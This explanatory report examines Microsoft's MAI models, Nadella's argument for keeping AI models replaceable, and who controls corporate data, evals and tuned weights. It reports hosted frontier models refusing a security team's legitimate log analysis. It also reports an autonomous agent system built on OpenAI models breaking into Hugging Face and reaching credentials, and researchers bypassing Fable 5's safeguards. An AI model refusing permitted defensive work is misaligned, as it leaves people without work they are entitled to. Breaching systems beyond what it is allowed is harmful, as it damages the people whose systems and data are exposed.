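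Usage-based billing gives customers a reason to care about efficiency, but it doesn't guarantee them a share of the saving. Suppose a task costs Microsoft 10 cents to run and uses credits worth 15 cents. If an MAI model cuts the cost to 4 cents and the task still uses 15 cents of credits, Microsoft's profit rises from 5 cents to 11 and the customer saves nothing. The customer saves only if the task uses fewer credits or each credit gets cheaper.

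Nadella said in October that Microsoft would "transfer those cost benefits to customers", and that MAI-Code-1-Flash was helping developers get more out of their AI credits. He didn't say how many fewer credits a typical job used. Developers who buy the models directly get at least one discount, since MAI-Voice-2-Flash costs $15 per million characters, about a third less than MAI-Voice-2.

Nadella also said he didn't want customers to buy too much and start "token maxing", or using tokens for the sake of it. But Microsoft earns more when they use more credits. A company could check whether it is benefiting by comparing the credits used per finished task before and after a switch to an MAI model. It would need to know when the switch happened, but by October 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that chooses the model for the user.

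## Why did Nadella say every model should be replaceable?

Nadella wanted every AI model to be replaceable so that a company could switch to another if the one it relied on became too expensive, refused a task or disappeared. On the July call, he said Microsoft could already do this because every model in its own system "is substitutable". In a post the same day, Suleyman extended the principle to other businesses, writing that every model in a product "should be substitutable" because any model a business depends on could vanish.

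### What stays when the model goes

For example, a company might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent needs the refund policy, notes on earlier dealings with the customer, and permission to send money through the payment system. In Nadella's design, the company keeps all of this in its own software, and the harness sends the model the relevant parts with each request. The company can then change the model and keep the policy, notes and permissions. If it had stored its notes in a model supplier's memory feature, or paid for a tuned model that only the supplier could run, it might lose the notes or the tuning when it switched.

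A company with this setup can move its work elsewhere if the supplier doubles its price, try another model if one refuses a legitimate task, and keep its agent running if the supplier withdraws the model. Nadella was most insistent about security work, telling analysts that a company can't be "left high and dry" when a model goes away, according to Microsoft's transcript.

The argument also suits Microsoft, which sells the software around the model and rents out the computers, whichever model customers choose. A reader responding to Ojha's *Satya's Convenient Truth*, a commentary on Nadella's ideas, pointed out that if companies can easily swap models, whoever supplies the harness has the leverage. But if any harness can run any model, companies can swap harnesses too, and the leverage goes back to whoever has the best model. The same reader thought Microsoft was betting that models would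 become interchangeable before platforms did.

### How to run Nadella's test

Nadella also proposed a test of whether a company is independent of its models. Podcast Digest's *The Rise of the Full-Stack Builder and Hyper-Leveraged Generalist* quotes an early version, in which he asked whether a company using model A could switch to model B "and climb up". If it could, he said, it was in control. To pass the version in the July essay, a company's evals must keep improving after it removes any given model.

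Nadella presumably meant improving the scores on evals, not the tests themselves, since ITPro quotes him saying that evals and model independence give Microsoft "a direct hill to climb". Improving a score is harder than matching it. A company that matches its old score with a new model can replace its supplier, but raising the score shows that it also knows how to make its product better without that supplier.

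Nadella (2026) gave fuller instructions in December, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*. He told companies to start with the most capable model they have and save traces, the records of what the agent did at each step. They should then write evals based on business outcomes, look for cheaper models that pass, and repeat the process as new evidence comes in. When a new frontier model comes out, they can run it on those evals immediately. They might remove it two days later because a smaller model with better context gets the same result for less money.

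Here is how a removal test might go at a hypothetical insurance company. Its agent assesses claims, and its eval consists of 500 past claims with known correct decisions. Model A gets 455 right, or 91%. The engineers cut off all access to A and connect model B to the same harness, and B gets 420 right, or 84%. They spend two weeks rewriting the instructions and improving how the harness finds policy documents. On 500 fresh claims, B then gets 450 right, or 90%.

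A sudden switch from A to B would initially lower accuracy by 7 points. At 1,000 claims a day, that is 70 extra mistakes every day until the engineers fixed the problem. The recovery suggests that the company can still improve its agent without A. If accuracy with B had stayed at 84%, much of the agent's skill would probably have been in A itself, or in instructions that only suited A.

The engineers need to cut A off completely because the company may be using it for tasks that nobody remembers. For example, many evals use a model to grade answers, and that model might be A. If so, the company would lose its eval along with its agent, and scores from a new grader might not be comparable with the old ones.

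The scoring method can also favour the old model. *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (Jaloza, 2026), published by Microsoft, warns that fixed reference answers cover only some of what an agent might produce. If the insurer had written its reference answers by tidying up A's output, B could lose marks for a correct answer in a different form. The article recommends criteria for each task and reusable scoring guides that experts refine.

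Nadella's real example is Unilever, which worked with Microsoft on a system for processing trade claims. The first version used a frontier model. The team wrote a benchmark for the job, saved traces and data from real claims, and used them to tune open-weight models until they did about as well as the frontier model at "a fraction of the cost". Unilever made the switch to save money, not because of an emergency. Nadella gave no scores and didn't say how long the switch took.

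### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Suleyman said a company could lose a model through a security incident, "a business or policy misalignment", or a geopolitical shift. He gave no examples, but seven weeks earlier Anthropic's customers had lost two models in a case that involved security, government policy and nationality.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order on the afternoon of 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, only three days after releasing them. Its other models stayed available.

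Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order. What outsiders know of its wording therefore comes from Anthropic. The suspension isn't in doubt. Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed when the government relaxed the controls.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic said less capable models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order.

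When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. A company that had tested Fable 5 in early June would therefore need to test it again in July.

The suspension supports Nadella's premise that a model can become unavailable overnight through no fault of the customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. But few companies can have built much around Fable 5 in three days, and those that had could return to an older Claude model without changing suppliers.

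A dispute over a whole company is harder to work around. In March the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). A customer that had to drop Anthropic because of that label could not switch to an older Claude model instead.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the July call, Nadella gave "the Hugging Face incident" as his example. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he didn't think OpenAI had meant any harm.

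Nadella said a company may need several models to repair the damage done by one, and that it can't be "subject to the refusals of one model". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the incident he was referring to. The security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models, which it used through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines.

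This is a real case of switching models under pressure, and it worked. Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. But analysing a log is a one-off job with no customers waiting for the result, so switching models for it is easier than replacing the model inside a product like Excel.

It's also unclear how many models refused. Hugging Face wrote about "models" and "providers" in the plural, and so did the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A separate article by Fortune (2026) mentions one unnamed model from one American company. If several suppliers' models refused, adding another frontier supplier might not have helped. Hugging Face ran the model that worked itself, so no outside company's filter could block it.

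Hugging Face's advice was therefore more specific than Nadella's. It told defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, which also keeps sensitive data in-house. It added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. SANS, a security training organisation, agreed that a local model sometimes makes more sense, although frontier models are usually the best available.

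Companies can also deal with refusals without changing models. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Suppliers can loosen the filters for defenders they can verify. But the supplier still controls access, and approval may not come in time for an emergency.

Open-weight models have their own political risk. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reported that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. A government can forbid a company to use a model it has already downloaded, even if deleting the company's copy would be difficult.

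### A second model or a second cloud?

Using several cloud providers is a different precaution from using several models. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it had to restore access on its own service, Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft Foundry. A customer with accounts at all four would still have had no Fable 5 in June. A company with ten models on Azure could lose access to all ten if Azure failed.

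| Problem | A different model on the same cloud | The same model on another cloud | An open-weight model on the company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government order or supplier withdraws the model | Helps, unless the order covers both | Doesn't help | Helps, if the law allows its use |
| The model refuses a legitimate task | Helps if its safeguards differ | Probably doesn't help | Often helps |
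| The model's supplier raises its price | Helps | Helps little | Helps if the company has the hardware |
| The cloud breaks down | Doesn't help | Helps | Helps |

Nadella's argument was about replacing models. On the same call, Hood described the goal as delivering the right model for each job "on the architecture called Azure", so Microsoft wasn't urging customers to spread their work across clouds.

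Microsoft does offer something close to the last column. A week before the call, it announced that the French company Mistral would bring its models to Microsoft's Sovereign Cloud, where customers can run them even in fully disconnected environments. That could appeal to a European government worried about another American export order, though the government would still depend on Microsoft's software.

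### Can the spare fail too?

A spare model is only useful if it still works when the main one doesn't. Suppose each of two models is unavailable on 1% of days. If the causes are unrelated, both will be out on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. If half of each model's outage days come from a shared cause, both will be out on about 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year.

The events of June suggest that shared causes are a concern. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially stop every supplier from releasing new frontier models. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but its tests support the claim that the same objection applied to its competitors. Every model it tried, including two from OpenAI and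 one open-weight model, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

This matters most for difficult work. Nadella argued in December that models are "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work, and a company should have many substitutes for that work. Only a few models are good enough for the hardest jobs, and several of those come from American companies that answer to the same government and use similar safeguards. So the claim that every model is replaceable is most convincing for routine tasks, where Microsoft is also most likely to use its own models.

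Models can also make the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text. The invented insurer could measure this by giving both models the same 500 claims. Say A gets 45 wrong and B gets 50 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 4 or 5 claims. Some overlap beyond that is normal, since some claims are harder than others. But if both are wrong on 30 claims, B will be a poor choice for checking A's work, even though it could replace A with little change in accuracy.

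### Tuning makes swapping harder

In his post, Suleyman tells companies to optimise their models, harnesses and training environments together, but also to keep every model replaceable. These goals are hard to combine because the more closely engineers fit a harness to one model, the worse it may fit the next.

Microsoft's own tests suggest that a model can be a poor fit for a harness. In the GitHub Copilot harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 built far fewer working web apps than GPT-5.4 Mini, although the two were almost level on a standard coding benchmark. The harness may not explain all of that gap, but a company that swapped one model for the other overnight would notice the difference. But the Kimi model improved in two harnesses it had never trained in, so some skills evidently carry over.

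Microsoft fits its MAI models closely to its products. For example, Microsoft AI trained a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash for Excel. If Microsoft lost that model, it could presumably send Excel requests to GPT-5.6 and get good answers, but at a higher cost until it trained another small model. If it lost GPT-5.6 instead, the small model couldn't simply take over the difficult requests.

The closest thing to a published test of removing a model comes from Microsoft's security system, which ran on OpenAI's models alone before Microsoft added an MAI model. The system could therefore still run without the MAI model, but it would score lower and cost more. Microsoft hasn't published the opposite test, in which it removes OpenAI's model and sends the hardest tasks to another supplier. That test would show much more about how independent Microsoft is.

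Anyone who replaces a model also needs to check the software that routes requests. Nadella recommends using "decision engines", small and fast classifiers that choose from a fixed set of options, to send difficult cases to frontier models and routine ones to smaller models. But which cases are difficult depends on the models, so after a small model is replaced, the classifier may keep sending the new one tasks that only the old one could do.

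### The work of keeping a spare

Nadella said on the call that the number of customers using several suppliers had risen fivefold, but that figure doesn't show how many of them could replace a model. A company might use OpenAI's models for writing and Anthropic's for code and have no tested substitute for either.

Testing substitute models for many agents takes a lot of work. Nadella said Levi Strauss was using OpenAI and Anthropic models as it introduced more than 1,000 specialised agents. If each agent had an eval of 100 tasks, trying one new model everywhere would take 100,000 runs. At 20 cents a run, that would cost $20,000, which a large company can easily afford. But having experts check 5% of the results, at five minutes each, would take more than 400 hours. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) lists other requirements of Nadella's approach, including good data systems, staff who have a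 reason to improve the AI, and strong governance.

Every extra supplier also means another contract, another set of access keys to protect and another company handling the data. Anthropic, for example, required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. A company whose own rules forbid that can't use Fable 5 as a fallback. A small firm may do better to keep one tested fallback model for the agent it depends on most than to try to make every model replaceable.

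## Does Microsoft's approach give companies control of their data and knowledge?

Microsoft's approach gives companies fairly good control of their data, but much less control of the MAI models they train on it. A company that follows Nadella's advice can stop OpenAI or Anthropic from learning from its work, and it could probably take its test sets and work records to another cloud. But if it tunes an MAI model under the licence Microsoft introduced in November 2026, it can run that model only on Azure.

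### The firm as a learning machine

When an analyst asked on the July call about protecting companies' intellectual property, Nadella replied that firms are learning machines and therefore need "their own learning machine", according to Microsoft's transcript. He said models should be "an input, not some extraction of the knowledge of the enterprise".

A firm learns when its staff find out what works and pass it on. Nadella wants software to do something similar by recording what AI agents did, keeping the corrections people made, scoring the results and using all of this to improve. The company buys a model's general ability and keeps what it learns from using the model. The firm's token capital is what builds up this way, including evals, work records, memory and tuned models. Nadella told Stratechery in June that it doesn't come from "a bunch of API calls", meaning paid requests to somebody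 else's model, and that a firm should have "some set of weights" of its own.

Nadella said in the same interview that he had first thought of models as stateless services, which keep nothing from one request to the next, and later as something like databases. His theory of the firm was also a plan for a Microsoft product, because he now wanted the company to build a "multi-tenant learning system", a shared platform on which each customer trains separately.

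Nadella made the economic argument in an essay on X on 14 June, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, summarises Nadella's fear that a few large models would capture most of the value from AI and leave little for the businesses that depend on them. Nadella compared this to the way outsourcing hollowed out manufacturing towns. Ojha highlighted the essay's political warning that society wouldn't permit AI that hollowed out entire industries.

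### Paying twice

Four weeks later, on 12 July, Nadella explained how he thought companies were losing that value. His second essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", starts from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose an engineer offers to sell an airline a way of saving fuel. The airline can't judge what the idea is worth without hearing it, but once it has, it no longer needs to pay. Patents partly solve this problem by letting the engineer reveal the idea and still own it.

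Nadella argued that AI creates a problem for the buyer, because a company that pays for a model also hands over "the proprietary knowledge you must reveal to make that intelligence useful", as PPC Land quotes him. He called this knowledge "exhaust". It includes the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, most importantly, the corrections people make when a model gets something wrong.

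For example, a building firm might use an agent to draft quotes. An experienced estimator corrects its drafts, adding two days for sloping sites on clay, or more scaffolding for a certain kind of roof. Nobody at the firm has written these rules down. After a thousand corrections, the agent's logs contain a good part of the estimator's judgement. If the model's supplier trains on those logs, its next model might give a rival builder the same advice. Fortune (2026) described a further worry that AI labs could use what they learn to compete with their own customers.

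Nadella's remedy was a "trust boundary" around a company's data, traces, evals, memory and adapted weights. Nothing, including the exhaust, would cross it without the company's consent. He quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the data software company Palantir, who said technical customers want to know "they own the means of production". Palantir, like Microsoft, sells software to companies that want this kind of control.

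Nadella didn't estimate how much knowledge leaks, and PPC Land pointed out that he cited no research measuring it. One firm's rule about clay would be a tiny part of a frontier model's training data and might have no noticeable effect. If hundreds of builders made the same correction, a model would be much more likely to learn it. The leak is probably greatest for knowledge that a whole trade shares. Losing that knowledge wouldn't put one builder far behind another, but it could let an AI supplier sell the trade's know-how to everybody, which is closer to what Nadella feared in his June essay.

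### What the contracts allow

The argument depends on whether suppliers learn from business customers. By default, suppliers have mostly promised not to train on what these customers send, which includes corrections typed by employees. OpenAI has made this promise for its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) since March 2023, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's commercial terms and Microsoft's terms for models on Azure contained similar promises in 2025. Suppliers can revise their terms, so a company has to check the version it signed.

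One important exception is feedback. PPC Land cites the documentation for a connector between Claude and HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software. Anthropic doesn't train on data that customers share through the connector unless, for example, they choose to give feedback or join a training programme. Under terms like these, typing "add two days for clay" as the next message is ordinary use, but the estimator may give the supplier permission to learn from those words by pressing a thumbs-down button and entering them in the comment box.

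Usage records are less clear. A supplier can promise not to train on a customer's documents and still count how many tokens a job takes, which tools the agent calls and how often people try again. Those figures wouldn't reveal the clay rule, but they could show a supplier which kinds of work customers pay most for, and so which products to build. Suppliers may also keep data for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Nadella complained that suppliers "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data", though he didn't name a supplier or cite a clause. His complaint could well be true of usage records and feedback even where the supplier doesn't train on documents or prompts.

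Consumers get weaker protection, including from Microsoft, which used consumer Copilot conversations for training unless users opted out. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account may therefore expose more of the company's information than its official AI agent does.

Nadella's claim about distillation was better supported. The Decoder confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training models on their models' outputs, and says the ban is mainly aimed at Chinese AI companies. Nadella called it "ironic" that the same suppliers rely on fair use to train on public data. He wrote that enterprises would demand the right to use outputs to tune or train their own models.

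These bans make his advice on the July call harder to follow than he suggested. He told analysts that a company can train its own model because "you have all the outputs, you have all the traces". But a trace combines work from several people and companies. In the builder's case, the estimator's corrections and the final quotes are the firm's own, but the model wrote the drafts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 bans referred to competing models, and it's debatable whether a small model that only prices roofs competes with GPT. A cautious company would train on the corrections and results, and ask for written permission before using the drafts.

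Microsoft can learn from OpenAI's models because it has rights to the technology, but its customers don't have those rights.

### Foundry and Frontier Tuning

Microsoft offers a set of products to address the problem. Besides models, Foundry supplies memory, secure places for agents to run code, tools for writing evals, and what Nadella called agents' "own self-improvement loops". He said on the July call that Foundry had 100,000 customers and that its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

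Frontier Tuning, which Microsoft introduced at Build on 2 June, goes further by training a model for one customer. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes how the customer brings in its documents, terminology and workflows, and a model then practises in a private reinforcement learning environment. The model uses simulated versions of the company's tools, so its mistakes don't affect real systems. The customer ends up with tuned models, a harness, skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) and embeddings (lists of numbers that help software find text with a similar meaning).

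All of this stays inside the customer's "compliance boundary", the part of Microsoft's cloud where the company's own security and access rules apply. The tuned models inherit those rules, so only people with access to the underlying data can use a model trained on it. This is sensible because a model trained on salary records might otherwise reveal them to anyone who asked. But it could limit how widely a company can share a model trained on many departments' files.

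In June, Frontier Tuning was available only as a private preview, in which Microsoft's engineers helped customers define the task, write the evals and run the training. In July, Microsoft set up a larger organisation for such work, the Microsoft Frontier Co., with 6,000 experts to place with customers. PPC Land noted that Nadella's July essay didn't explain how a smaller company without such engineers could follow his advice. Microsoft can provide that help, but its employees may then understand a customer's learning machine better than the customer does.

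Microsoft promises that the customer owns the result. According to The Context's *Frontier Tuning Turns Enterprise Tuning Paths Into Microsoft Platform Assets* (2026), the customer keeps ownership of both the data and the model, which stay in its environment. Suleyman wrote that a company's knowledge becomes part of the model "and it stays yours". He also announced that Microsoft would build a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, and that the clinic would own it. The clinic will use the model first, and other organisations will later be able to access it through Foundry.

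In November Microsoft added MAI Licensed Weights. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) explains that the customer runs a customised MAI model in its own Azure account, while Microsoft keeps the weights unpublished. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) adds that the models may run only in Azure. Microsoft AI says the licence is initially available only to customers who work with the Frontier Co.

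### The McKinsey result

Microsoft's best-known evidence for tuning is the McKinsey result, in which tuned MAI models beat GPT-5.5. Suleyman presented it in his June keynote. In his launch post that day, he seems to describe the same test without naming McKinsey, and adds that the tuned model cost roughly a tenth as much.

The post leaves out the same details as the keynote. The winning rate could be 90%, or 52% in a close field. It's also unclear whether the tenth refers to token prices or the cost of finished work. Microsoft's post on Frontier Tuning lists McKinsey as a customer but gives no result for it, and quotes Pearson, EY and the Josh Bersin Company instead.

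A 90% saving also has to cover the cost of tuning. If tuning costs $500,000 and the company used to spend $1 million a year on the task, it recovers that cost in under seven months. If it spent only $100,000 a year, recovering the cost would take more than five years, and the company might well want to switch to a newer base model and tune again before then.

Later results are a little more specific. Optimizely, which makes software for testing websites, said that tuning a Microsoft model raised its score on a code-writing benchmark from 66.1 to 83.6. The tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fifteenth of the cost per successful result. AT&T said its tuned model was 50 times cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol for standard analysis of its 5G network and did better on test examples that the model hadn't seen in training. Microsoft AI chose these customers for its product page, so they are probably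 among its best cases.

The results make it plausible that a company's own records can turn a cheap model into a very good specialized one. They don't show whether McKinsey or AT&T could keep using that model after leaving Microsoft.

### From the model supplier to the platform supplier

Sofi thinks Nadella's advice is sound but moves companies' dependence elsewhere. If companies can easily replace one model with another, model suppliers have to compete on price and the profit shifts to whatever customers can't easily replace. That includes data centres, storage and the tools around the model, which Microsoft sells.

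Economists call the model a complement to the cloud, because customers buy the two together. When a complement gets cheaper, people have more to spend on the other product. Sofi compares this to Microsoft's strategy with MS-DOS, its early operating system. Microsoft licensed MS-DOS to any PC maker that wanted it, competition among the makers drove down PC prices, and much of the money went to Microsoft.

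Switching clouds can also be harder than switching models. A company that builds its data stores, agents and permissions with Azure's own services may have to rebuild them and retrain the people who run them if it moves elsewhere. Sofi cites a two-year investigation by Britain's competition regulator, which found that technical barriers, software licences and charges for taking data out tie customers to their cloud suppliers. Customers also have few alternatives, as Amazon has about 28% of the market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%.

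The Context makes a similar point about Frontier Tuning, which it describes as a combination of a Microsoft model, a Microsoft development tool and the customer's own tuning loop. The better the loop works, the more a customer loses by leaving.

Microsoft's best reply is that customers can use its platform without using its models. Nadella told Stratechery that customers could tune an open-weight model with Fireworks, another AI company, and put it into Copilot. Microsoft also signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models with Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and others. The Decoder ran an article titled *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*. That motive is fairly obvious, but a customer who tunes an open-weight model can still take it elsewhere.

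Microsoft could also argue that depending on a company that rents out computers is less dangerous than depending on one that might compete with you. It earns money when customers use its computers, whether or not it learns a builder's pricing rules. This argument is good for a builder, a hospital or an airline, but weaker for a software company, because Microsoft may compete with it. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft wants to sell its own agents for coding, security and office work.

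Ojha offers some support for Microsoft's side, arguing that an ecosystem with many participants gives customers more ways to switch providers than a world with a handful of AI labs, even if Microsoft benefits from it. That seems right about models, but how easily a customer can leave Azure depends on what it has built there.

### What a customer could take away

Owning something under a contract doesn't guarantee that a customer can use it elsewhere, and this gap is largest for a tuned MAI model. Training starts from Microsoft's weights and changes them. The customer may own those changes, but they are useless without the original weights, which Microsoft only licenses. An open-weight model doesn't have this problem because the customer can download the original weights.

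| Asset | Who controls it | Use outside Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Evals | The company | Possible if it keeps the tasks and scoring rules as ordinary files |
| Work records | The company, though a model supplier may restrict training on its model's outputs | Possible, with the same restriction |
| Memory | The company | The text can move, but a different embedding model has to process it again |
| Training environment | The company controls its tasks, Microsoft the service that runs them | The company has to rebuild the simulated tools |
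| Tuned MAI model | The customer owns the tuned version, according to Microsoft, but needs a licence for the weights | Not allowed under MAI Licensed Weights |
| Tuned open-weight model | The company, under the original model's licence | Possible on any suitable hardware |

The entries for evals, records and memory describe what is technically possible. In its post on Frontier Tuning, Microsoft emphasises that everything stays inside the customer's boundary but doesn't describe how to export any of it. A company should therefore try an export before it has thousands of evals to move.

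Some MAI models are available outside Azure. Suleyman wrote in June that developers would be able to get them through Fireworks, Baseten and OpenRouter, and tune the weights themselves. But he didn't say that a customer could move a model from Frontier Tuning to one of those services. As of August, most MAI models weren't available to download, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. It lists MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft adapted from another developer's open-weight model, as the main exception.

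Suppose a law firm wants to leave Azure after two years. It has 5,000 eval cases, 300,000 work records and a tuned MAI model that reviews contracts. At 200 kilobytes each, the records total 60 gigabytes and would cost about $5 to move at 9 cents a gigabyte. Rebuilding the agent might take six engineers three months, which would cost $270,000 at $15,000 per engineer per month. The firm could not take the tuned model with it, but it could train an open-weight replacement on its records and use its evals to measure how much better or worse the replacement was.

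So the firm would lose the model but keep most of what it needs to make another. It would be better off than a company whose corrections exist only in a supplier's logs. But it would still lack the independence Nadella describes, because his test is what happens when a model goes away, and a firm that leaves Azure loses its MAI model and the platform at the same time.

The example also suggests that data charges aren't the main obstacle for this kind of work. Sofi notes that from January 2027 the European Union's Data Act will ban cloud suppliers from charging customers to take their data out. The ban would save the law firm $5. The Act also requires suppliers to remove technical and contractual obstacles to switching, which could matter much more, though no regulator can make a harness written for Azure's services run unchanged on Amazon's.

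Sofi advises companies to keep data and evals in portable formats, limit their use of services that only one cloud offers, and keep using a second cloud where practical. For a company tuning an MAI model, a cheaper precaution would be to tune an open-weight model on the same records once or twice a year and run both through the same evals. If the open-weight model scores 88% and the MAI model 91%, the company knows that leaving would mean losing about three points of accuracy and doing the rebuilding. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up* suggests that some of Nadella's advice might be easier to follow by switching to open-source AI. For a company that gets nearly the same score from both models, that may be the better choice from the start.

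## How far had MAI replaced OpenAI and Anthropic models in Microsoft's products by December 2026?

By December 2026, MAI models had taken over some tasks in Microsoft's products, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remained in use and probably handled most tasks. MAI had made the most progress in security, where it was used in over 40% of Microsoft's code scans. In GitHub Copilot, it was one of many options. The clearest figure for the Office apps is from early July, when MAI's share was tiny.

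### The starting point in July

On 8 July, two weeks before Nadella's essay, Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that MAI models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook, while Copilot as a whole handled millions. If those figures were 50,000 and 5 million, MAI's share was 1%, but the wording would fit any share from about 0.2% to 4.5%.

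The share was probably even smaller. Three weeks later Microsoft reported more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, so 5 million prompts a week would be only one for every six seats. That seems too low, since Nadella said people used Copilot about as much each week as Outlook and Teams. At ten prompts per seat, the weekly total would be 300 million, and 50,000 prompts would be one in 6,000.

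Bloomberg's figure also helps explain why Nadella counted Outlook among the early successes while Microsoft AI was still "extending" its training method there. If MAI models were answering Outlook prompts in early July, at least some users already had one, so "extending" presumably meant widening a trial.

Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". Nadella's essay was milder and kept a place for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Channel Insider notes that Microsoft gets OpenAI's models on unusually good terms, which may be why Suleyman singled out Anthropic. Microsoft would no longer have to pay a supplier if it replaced Claude, but replacing GPT might mainly save chip time.

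### GitHub Copilot: a choice in the menu

The rollout is easiest to see in GitHub Copilot because users can see and choose the models. In July, Nadella said that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash. On the October earnings call, he said that MAI Code Flash had reached 3 million GitHub Copilot users in the previous month, according to 东方财富网's *微软财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript. That is about 6% of the 50 million users GitHub Copilot had in July. The share of monthly active users would be higher if many of the 50 million weren't active every month.

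The share of users doesn't measure how much of the work the MAI model handled, though. A developer who tried it once and went back to Claude would count as a user of both. If the 3 million users sent it a fifth of their requests and made as many requests on average as everyone else, it would handle about 1.2% of all requests.

On 17 November, GitHub added MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, describing them as a step from "lightweight coding assistance to complex, agentic software engineering". According to らぼまる's *MAI Code 2、FlashがGitHub Copilotに登場* (2026), MAI Code 2 is available to paying users, from the Pro plan up to Enterprise, while Flash is also available to free users and students. Users can choose either model, and companies can control their staff's access to MAI models. GitHub added two new OpenAI models on the same day, so it was expanding its range of models rather than replacing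 OpenAI's.

Microsoft was trying to win developers over on price. 吴 reports that on Microsoft's coding benchmarks, MAI Code 2 costs an average of 31 cents per task, compared with 76 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.31 for Claude Opus 5.5. But TrustList points out that Microsoft calculated its own costs with a 50% promotional discount. At full price, MAI Code 2 would cost about 62 cents per task, still only about a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 but about four-fifths of the cost of Sol.

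The discount matters even more for MAI Code 2 Flash. It costs about 5 cents per task, 65% as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Without the discount, it would cost 30% more than Luna. These are the prices customers pay, not Microsoft's costs of running the models.

### Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat

In the Office apps, Microsoft usually chooses the model. Millward reported that 90% of Copilot queries in October used the automatic mode, so Microsoft could have used an MAI model for many of them. MAI's actual share could have been 1% or 60%, because Nadella didn't split the 90% by model in his prepared remarks on Copilot.

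Copilot's daily users also rose nearly 50% in one quarter. If prompts grew at the same rate, MAI's traffic had to grow as fast to keep its share. Even ten times July's 50,000 prompts would be a small part of the total.

The main change in November was MAI Work Flash, an office model Microsoft derived from MAI Code 2 Flash. TrustList describes it as one model for Microsoft 365 and Fabric IQ, a service that gives AI agents business data. In July, Excel had its own specially trained version of a coding model. One model for several apps is easier to maintain, and Microsoft could introduce it in Copilot Chat or PowerPoint without training a separate model for each. It might also be less accurate than a model trained in a single app.

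The directory entry doesn't list the Microsoft 365 products that use MAI Work Flash. Excel and Outlook are the most likely, since they already used MAI models in July. Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next on Nadella's list, and using the same model across products would be a natural way to add them, but that is a guess.

PowerPoint already used MAI-Image-2.5 to edit pictures, and in November Microsoft released a successor, MAI Image 2.7. Other companies' models may be easiest to replace completely in image and speech features, because one narrow model can do the whole job. Excel, by contrast, needs a large model as a backup for requests its small model can't handle.

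Microsoft also launched Office in Copilot, which puts Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app, at its Ignite conference on 17 November. In *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, Constantin (2026) reports that Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work", and describes Microsoft's new models as the other big launch of the day. Putting Excel inside Copilot doesn't by itself change which model answers users. It could make later changes easier, since more requests would start in an app where Microsoft normally picks the model.

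| Product | MAI model | Default or option | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
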